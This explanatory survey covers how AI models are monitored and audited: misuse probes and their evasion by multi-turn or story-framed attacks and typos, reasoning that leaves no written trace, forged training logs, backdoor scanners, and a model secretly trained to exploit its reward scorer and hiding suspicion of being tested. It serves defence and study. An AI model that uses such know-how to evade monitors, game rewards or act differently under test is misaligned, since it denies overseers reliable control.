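AI agents can work for hours on a task that is mostly harmless. To find the harmful parts, Alfano and colleagues built the Iris Cyber Probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. It includes a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from token to token, so each score can depend on what happened earlier in the session. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters.

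They compared it with a text monitor, the language model Kimi K3, which rated one passage at a time with the earlier conversation as context. They set the thresholds so that each monitor would flag at most 5 or 1 per cent of harmless validation sessions. On new sessions, the results were:

| Setting | Measure | Iris probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Harmful passages caught | 93.1 per cent | 72.7 per cent |
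| 5 per cent | Harmless passages flagged | 10.8 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| 5 per cent | Harmful sessions caught | 94.1 per cent | 92.6 per cent |
| 5 per cent | Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4 per cent | 5.9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | Harmful passages caught | 65.0 per cent | 27.7 per cent |
| 1 per cent | Harmful sessions caught | 80.2 per cent | 64.9 per cent |

At the 5 per cent setting, the probe is much better than Kimi K3 at locating harm, but the two are almost equally good at identifying which sessions to review. The probe leads by more at the 1 per cent setting, but the comparison there slightly favours it. Kimi K3 gives whole-number scores, so its threshold could not be set as finely, and it flagged only 23 harmless validation sessions, compared with the probe's 38. The probe had also learned from about a million passages labelled under the policy used in the test, while Kimi K3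 had only a written description of that policy. A text classifier trained on the same labels might do better.

Most of the probe's alarms on passages labelled harmless came from sessions that also contained harmful ones. It flagged 21 per cent of the passages labelled harmless in those sessions, but only 0.8 per cent in entirely harmless sessions. When the researchers read some of these supposed false alarms, many of the passages seemed to be harmful ones that the labelling model had missed.

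An alarm also has to come early enough. In about two thirds of the harmful sessions, the probe's first alarm came before or during the first harmful passage. In 28 per cent it came later, and in 6 per cent it never came. A late alarm can still stop the rest of an attack, but the agent may already have deleted a file or stolen a password.

The harmless sessions in the main test were deliberately difficult. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the same 5 per cent setting flagged only 0.56 per cent. That is still about one false alarm in every 180 sessions, so a company with many customers would need a second check before blocking anyone.

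With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced Beam's output by 0.6 per cent. But the probe had its own GPU, in addition to the four running Beam, so output per GPU fell by about 20 per cent. When the probe shared one of Beam's four GPUs instead, output fell by 4.8 per cent, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Attacks spread over several turns

Attackers can begin with innocent questions and reveal their purpose gradually. The probe Google DeepMind selected missed 26 per cent of such attacks, compared with 14 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote cyberattack requests as stories, the probe missed 42 per cent and Flash 21 per cent. But Flash wrongly flagged 20 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11 per cent for the probe. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods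 do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks from the security company Gray Swan. Before monitoring, 8.27 per cent of attempts had succeeded against Beam. Only 0.56 per cent succeeded without being flagged by the probe. However, the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so could not search for its weaknesses. Even so, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour.

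### Typos and rounding errors

Changes that hardly affect a prompt's meaning can still affect a probe. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that a typo rotated the activation at the affected token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees in three open models. If an activation of length one points along the probe's direction, a rotation of 50 degrees cuts its component in that direction from 1 to 0.64. The typo's effect falls below 15 per cent of its original size within about ten tokens.

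A probe that reads only the end of a message is therefore vulnerable to typos near the end. David and colleagues trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, then added about three small errors to each message, such as a wrong letter or a missing full stop. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, these errors cut detection from 97.4 to 85.4 per cent. Probes that combined information from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point.

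Typos in every second word reduced detection more, by nearly four points even with the better ways of combining tokens and by about 17 points with a simple average. For probes that read a single position, the researchers tried adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activations there. They did this in a separate branch of the computation, so the model's answer didn't change. On the first set of typos, the added text reduced the loss in detection from 12 points to 0.6.

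Differences between servers matter less. A server may change the order of its additions depending on how many requests it processes together, and the order can affect the result because computers round after each step. Suppose a computer rounds to whole numbers. Then 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 rounds to 1, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Real rounding errors are far smaller.

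Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open models and varied the number of requests per batch and the precision of the arithmetic. This changed 0.076 per cent of verdicts when the probes read only the prompt and 2.8 per cent when they read generated text. The changes on generated text occurred mostly because rounding had led the model to generate different words. The rate was 12.9 per cent where the text differed and no more than 0.15 per cent where it was the same.

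The verdicts changed about equally often in both directions, so many of the changes did not show up in the overall accuracy. An investigator who reruns a conversation to check an alarm may get a different answer from the model and a different verdict from the probe. Saving the original text would avoid most of this problem. Khatri's probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, so the rates could differ for misuse.

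### New kinds of misuse and new models

Probes work best on examples that resemble their training data. David and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It was 0.998 when the training and test prompts came from the same 29 datasets. When the researchers left one dataset out of training and tested on it, the AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. The typos lowered it only to 0.993. A new dataset may differ in style as well as in the kind of attack, so new kinds of misuse may not explain the whole drop.

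The Iris probe had a similar weakness. At the 1 per cent setting, it caught 92 per cent of harmful sessions from the researchers' synthetic attacks but 73 per cent of those from real deployments. Text monitors were better than the probe at very low false-alarm rates on isolated requests, which differ from the long sessions in the probe's training data. A developer should therefore keep adding examples from real use to the training data. Detecting a different danger, such as help with biological weapons, would require a new policy and new training data.

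A new model needs a new probe, even if the policy stays the same. The probe's weights multiply particular coordinates of one model's activations, and separately trained models may represent the same concept in different coordinates. Suppose the probe's weights are w = (1, 0), and a harmful request produces the activation (3, 0) in the old model and (0, 3) in the new one. The signal is just as strong, but the probe's score falls from 3 to 0. The new activations may also have a different number of entries.

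Fine-tuning usually changes a model less than training from scratch does, but it can still shift the scores enough to make the old threshold wrong. Developers should at least retest the probe after every update. Retraining it takes fairly little work because they can run the same labelled conversations through the new model. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe partly on conversations that other models had produced, and used Beam only to compute the activations. A text monitor has the advantage that it can often be used on a new model unchanged, because its input is text.

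### When written reasoning reveals less

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act. One AI agent typically reviews another's actions and reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This review works only if the written text contains the reasoning that matters. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

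One reason is that models can now solve harder problems without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the earlier models that AISI tested was about 6 minutes. Such a capable model could also plan something harmful without leaving a trace in its text.

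Anthropic's interpretability team gave the same reason for changing its priorities that month. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which makes monitoring activations more urgent. The team now spends more of its effort on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

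Probes that detect misuse are only partial evidence that probes could detect a model's hidden plans. Misuse probes are trained on requests and answers that a person or another model can read and label. A hidden plan may leave no such text, so researchers would need another way to tell which activations belong to it. Probes can also become less reliable when a model is optimized against them.

Like steering, a probe protects a model only while the model's operator runs the probe. Reflection AI has published instructions for adding its probe to vLLM and SGLang, two programs that companies use to serve models, so that other hosts can monitor their customers more easily.

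## Checking that an intervention was made and still works

A customer of one of those hosts usually can't see whether the host has switched the probe on. Other interventions raise the same problem of checking whether the developer carried out the step, whether it had the claimed effect, and whether that effect is still there in the version people use today.

A developer can make an intervention that doesn't work or that later stops working. For example, a data filter may miss too many documents to make a difference. After Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their models, further training left almost all of the edit in place but brought most of the refusals back.

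What people can check depends on their access:

| Place | Developer | Outside auditor | Downloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Dataset, filter logs, saved checkpoints | The same records, if the developer shares them | The dataset, if the developer published it |
| Weights | Versions before and after the change | Both versions, if the developer shares them | The released file, and how it behaves after fine-tuning |
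| Neurons | Which neurons changed, and their activations on any input | The same, with both versions | Activations on any input, but often no earlier version to compare |
| Directions | Serving code, settings and live activations | Tests on the running server | Only what happens on the downloader's own computer |

### Why weights can't prove that data was left out

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed that nobody can use a model's final weights to prove that the developer left a document out of training, because other data can lead to the same weights. This is possible because a gradient step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average.

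Different batches of training data can change a model's weights in exactly the same way. For example, if a model has a single weight θ and a loss of ½(x − θ)² on each number x, the gradient is θ − x. When θ is 3, a batch of 2 and 6 gives gradients of 1 and −3, which average −1. A batch of 3 and 5 gives gradients of 0 and −2, which also average −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, both batches move θ to 3.1. A developer who trained on 2 and 6 could therefore claim to have trained on 3 and 5, and no one could disprove it from the weights alone.

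A training log doesn't prove that a model was trained without an unwanted example either. An auditor can repeat each logged step and check that it leads to the next saved weights, but has to allow for small differences because computers round differently. For every step that used the example, the developer can search for a batch without it that produces nearly the same update, then write that batch into the log without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

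Large batches make forging easier because their average gradients vary less, so many different batches give similar updates. The variance of a batch's average gradient is σ²/b, where σ² is the variance for single examples and b is the batch size. With 1,000 examples per batch, the average typically varies about 32 times less than a single example's gradient. In tests on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, forged steps with batches of this size ended about 10⁻⁶ away from the recorded weights, not counting hardware noise.

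Those tests focused on hiding one example at a time. Hiding a whole field such as virology would mean forging many steps using text about other subjects, which may be much harder. Forging a log also doesn't change what the model can do, so for dangerous knowledge it is more important to test the model's abilities, including after an attempt to restore the knowledge. But someone who wants their personal data removed cares whether the model was trained on it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim a developer can support is that it ran a particular procedure, and that outsiders need a way to check this.

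### Proving which data went in

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose such a procedure, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the auditor the dataset, the training code and settings, the random seeds, and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The auditor could repeat the entire training run, but this would cost as much as the original. The procedure therefore combines cheaper checks:

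1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the document changes. The combined hashes, plus a random number the developer picks, determine both the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. The auditor recomputes the hashes and checks that the developer used the right starting weights and order.
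3. The auditor tests a sample of documents to see whether the model had just learned them at the checkpoint where the log places them.
4. The auditor looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints and retrains the model over the suspicious stretches.

The first step guards against forgery. Swapping even one document changes the order of all the others, so the developer can't alter one batch without changing the rest of the log.

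The third step relies on a temporary form of memorization:

memorization of document d = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

Suppose the average loss on held-out documents is 3.2. If the loss on d is also 3.2 before training reaches it and 3.0 just afterwards, its memorization rises from 0 to 0.2. The effect then fades. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and, more clearly, in the larger Pythia models. With a sample of 1 per cent of the data, the new checks use about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining.

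These checks are good at catching a developer who invents checkpoints or joins two training runs. They are weaker against a developer who secretly adds data, which is the more likely way to cheat on a safety filter. The auditor can't test for memorization of documents that aren't in the log. In experiments with GPT-2, adding 5 per cent of computer code to one of 18 stretches of training caused a visible jump in the weights, and retraining that stretch exposed the addition. But Choi and colleagues say their checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches.

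Random retraining is likely to catch cheating only if the cheating is widespread. If the developer added data to nine of 18 stretches, an auditor who retrained five at random would have a 98.5 per cent chance of including at least one of the nine. The chance would fall to 28 per cent if the developer added data to only one stretch.

The procedure also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't know the data in advance. The auditor needs suitable hardware and access to trade secrets, though Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Even a perfect proof would show only which documents the developer used, so the auditor would still have to search them for hazardous material.

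Some later work checks the results of unlearning instead. Ideally, an auditor would compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data, but the retrained model is rarely available. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) replaces that comparison with a statistical test of the model's outputs. Such tests have problems too, and *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2024 paper titled *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile*.

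### What a hash or a block of zeros proves

Developers can also publish a hash of the whole model file. If an auditor reports the hash of the file they tested, a downloader can compute the hash of their own copy and confirm that the audit applies to it. The hash doesn't show how the developer trained the model or whether it is safe. It also changes when someone converts the file to another format or compresses it, even if the model behaves almost the same. Users of a closed model can't compute the hash because they never receive the file.

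Some interventions are visible to anyone who has the model's weights. SGTM, for example, collects hazardous knowledge in set-aside weights, which the developer then sets to zero. An inspector who finds the zeros can confirm that this part of the model no longer contributes anything, but not that it ever held the hazardous knowledge, since a developer could train a model in the ordinary way and then set an unimportant block to zero. The remaining weights could also still contain the knowledge.

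An auditor could learn more from the model as it was before the block was deleted. If deleting the block greatly raises the loss on virology but hardly changes it on other text, the block held knowledge of virology. The auditor would still need a recovery test to see how much of that knowledge remains in the rest of the model. Someone who downloads the model can run the recovery test too, but normally can't examine the full version, which the developer has good reason to keep private.

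Removing a direction v from a weight matrix leaves a similar mark. If v has length one and W′ = W − vvᵀW, then:

vᵀW′ = vᵀW − (vᵀv)vᵀW = 0

Anyone who knows the direction v can do this multiplication to confirm that the matrix no longer writes along it. The check does not cover other matrices, or other directions that could produce the same behaviour.

Harmful changes can be much harder to see. Papailiopoulos's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) is about how editing neurons can hide a harmful behaviour in a model.

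### Checking steering and probes on a server

Steering vectors and probes are normally part of the software that runs the model, so turning them on or off doesn't change the model file or its hash. *AASE* (2026), for example, describes probes that check a running model's activations for harmful content, attacks on agents and breaches of company policy. A developer who claims to use such a system needs to provide evidence about the server as well as the weights.

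An auditor with access to the server can check steering by recording the activations just before and after the point where the vector should be added. If the developer claims to add αv to the activations at every token, the two recordings should differ by αv at every token, apart from rounding. The auditor also has to check every route to the model, since the developer might apply steering in the app but not in the API.

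To check a probe, the auditor can send test conversations with known scores through the live system and confirm that the right alarms reach someone who can act on them. This shows that the probe is running, but measuring its error rates requires a separate test on new data. The developer could also switch the probe off after the audit, so regular unannounced tests and protected logs of software changes would give better evidence than a single test.

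None of this lets someone who downloads the model see what the developer's server does. They can run a published probe on their own computer, but they then have to check that it works there.

### Scanning a downloaded model

Someone who downloads a model can test its safety by sending it harmful prompts. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) points out that this is slow, that no set of prompts covers every danger, and that someone could train a model to refuse the harmful prompts in well-known tests while answering other harmful prompts. Google's Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) instead measures how far apart the model's activations for harmful and harmless text are. Safety training increases this separation, and some methods of removing safety training reduce it.

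*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tested AMS on 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. AMS classified ten correctly, or 71 per cent. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 88 per cent. The separation scores were also imprecise enough that a different sample of prompts could have put many models on the other side of the threshold.

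The errors are easier to understand when grouped by type of change. In the table, a similarity of 1 means the refusal direction has not changed.

| Change to the model | Example | Separation | Similarity of refusal direction | What detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training, or training removed | Base models, Dolphin variants | 0.5 to 1.4 | Not given | Low separation |
| Refusal direction removed, separation reduced | Llama 3.1, abliterated | 3.33 | 0.30 | Low separation |
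| Refusal direction removed, separation kept | Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 0.84 | Changed direction |
| Fine-tuned to comply | DarkIdol 1.2 | 5.45 | Unchanged | Nothing in AMS |

DarkIdol complied with 97 per cent of harmful requests but had the highest separation in the table. It apparently still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but answers the harmful ones anyway. Across all the models, separation accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in how often they complied.

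The tool's PyPI page, *AMS*, therefore overstates what the tool detects when it lists "uncensored" fine-tuned models among those whose safety directions collapse. A low score is a good reason to investigate a model, but a high score is weak evidence that it is safe. The scanner takes seconds on a suitable GPU, so it is most useful for screening large collections of models before slower tests.

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes Microsoft's backdoor scanner, which doesn't require the user to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, it exploits the way models memorize poisoned training data. On a task where the trigger always produced the same output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. A scanner with a false-alarm rate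 of 20 per cent would still raise none on 13 clean models about once in 18 tries, so the sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare. The method also focuses on fixed triggers, and an attacker could use one that varies.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Someone who downloads both a fine-tuned model and the model it came from can run them on the same text and compare each neuron's activations. Neurons that changed a lot are the first to examine. Shone and Dunlap used this kind of comparison to find neurons that hid supposedly unlearned knowledge, then restored some of the correct answers by reversing the changes. The comparison alone would not have shown that these neurons hid the knowledge, because fine-tuning also changes neurons for harmless reasons, such as a new writing style.

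The comparison can also use learned directions. Anthropic built a tool that compares the sparse autoencoder features of two models. It can flag thousands of differences, only a few of which may matter for safety. The differences Anthropic confirmed include a feature that controls pro-government censorship and propaganda in Qwen3-8B and a related DeepSeek model. An auditor can use such a tool to find candidate features, but then has to change each one and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

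*CANARY* uses a similar comparison to look for poisoned fine-tuning data. In its experiments, the comparison separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly when only 1 per cent of the examples were poisoned. The harmful behaviour did not show up in the model's answers until more than 7.5 per cent were poisoned.

A result this good may partly reflect how researchers build their test models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow topic leaves traces of that topic throughout a model's activations. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data removed most of them. An attacker or developer could easily train on such a mixture, so a tool that depends on these traces may fail outside the laboratory.

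### Turning activations into text

Anthropic has also used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first copy turns an activation vector h into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct h from the text alone. Training reduces the error:

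loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction of h‖²

The second copy can't reconstruct the activation well if the text leaves out something important about it. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, and the rest could include something that matters for safety.

The most detailed example published in May 2026 is Anthropic's use of the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training examples and found English prompts paired with answers in other languages.

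The method also helps detect when a model suspects it is being tested, which matters for checking a safety intervention because the model may then behave better than it would in normal use. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test in more than 5 per cent of conversations. In seven of those evaluations, the model never mentioned the suspicion in its answers. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, which is some evidence that the descriptions reflect what the model represents. The percentages mean little, because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens per conversation and counted the conversation if any one of them suggested a test.

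In a separate experiment, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had secretly trained to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers. Earlier attempts to find this motive had relied on the training data. Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes found it without that data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, and an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not reveal the general motive. When the agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained documents describing the scoring errors, an ordinary search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

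The descriptions also contain false details. One mentioned a particular historical source when the text was only about Korean historical records in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes, especially those that appeared at several tokens, were more reliable than specific claims. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses with other methods. An auditor who suspects from a description that an intervention has failed should likewise test this with other methods before reporting it.

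### Are the test models too easy?

Researchers usually evaluate auditing tools on "model organisms", models they have trained to have a flaw. They know what the tool should find, but the way they planted the flaw may make it unrealistically easy to detect.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 variants (54 in an earlier version of the study) of two models with about 1 billion parameters. They used up to seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, about cake baking, Italian food and military submarines. Within each group, they matched how often the models showed the quirk, so a tool couldn't do better on one variant just because it showed the quirk more often.

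The training method still made a large difference. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It usually did worst or second worst on models whose quirk came from data mixed into the developer's normal preference training, rather than from a separate round of fine-tuning afterwards. Mixing in the data is closer to how a real model might acquire an unwanted behavior.

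The researchers also trained 96 more models to imitate the first group. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3 per cent of the time in their imitators, and 5.6 per cent of the time in imitators of models trained with DPO. Adding unrelated training data did not reliably make the quirks harder to find. Of eight comparisons, the oracle's accuracy fell in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four.

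These results suggest that an auditing tool can look much better than it is when it is tested on only a few conventional models. The models were small and their quirks harmless, so the exact figures may not apply to deception in a frontier model. The best results also generally required a comparison with a model that lacked the quirk. Someone checking a fine-tuned copy of a public model can compare it with the original, but an auditor of an entirely new model often has no such reference.

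Poorly made test models can also make auditing look too hard. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models' general abilities, and retraining them with DPO repaired much of the damage. The logit lens, which turns middle-layer activations into word predictions, tended to improve more at revealing the rule in models whose general abilities improved more. The researchers found a similar link in 19 models from the *Lottery* study.

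Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by mixing the weights of the flawed model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_flawed

If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.60 in the flawed model, q = 0.5 gives 0.55. A lower q keeps the model closer to the original but may weaken the planted behaviour, so researchers have to measure both.

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in several ways and reporting how strongly each model shows its planted behaviour. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a new model should be able to say which planted behaviours the same tools detected in test models, how often they missed them, and how similar those models were to the new one.
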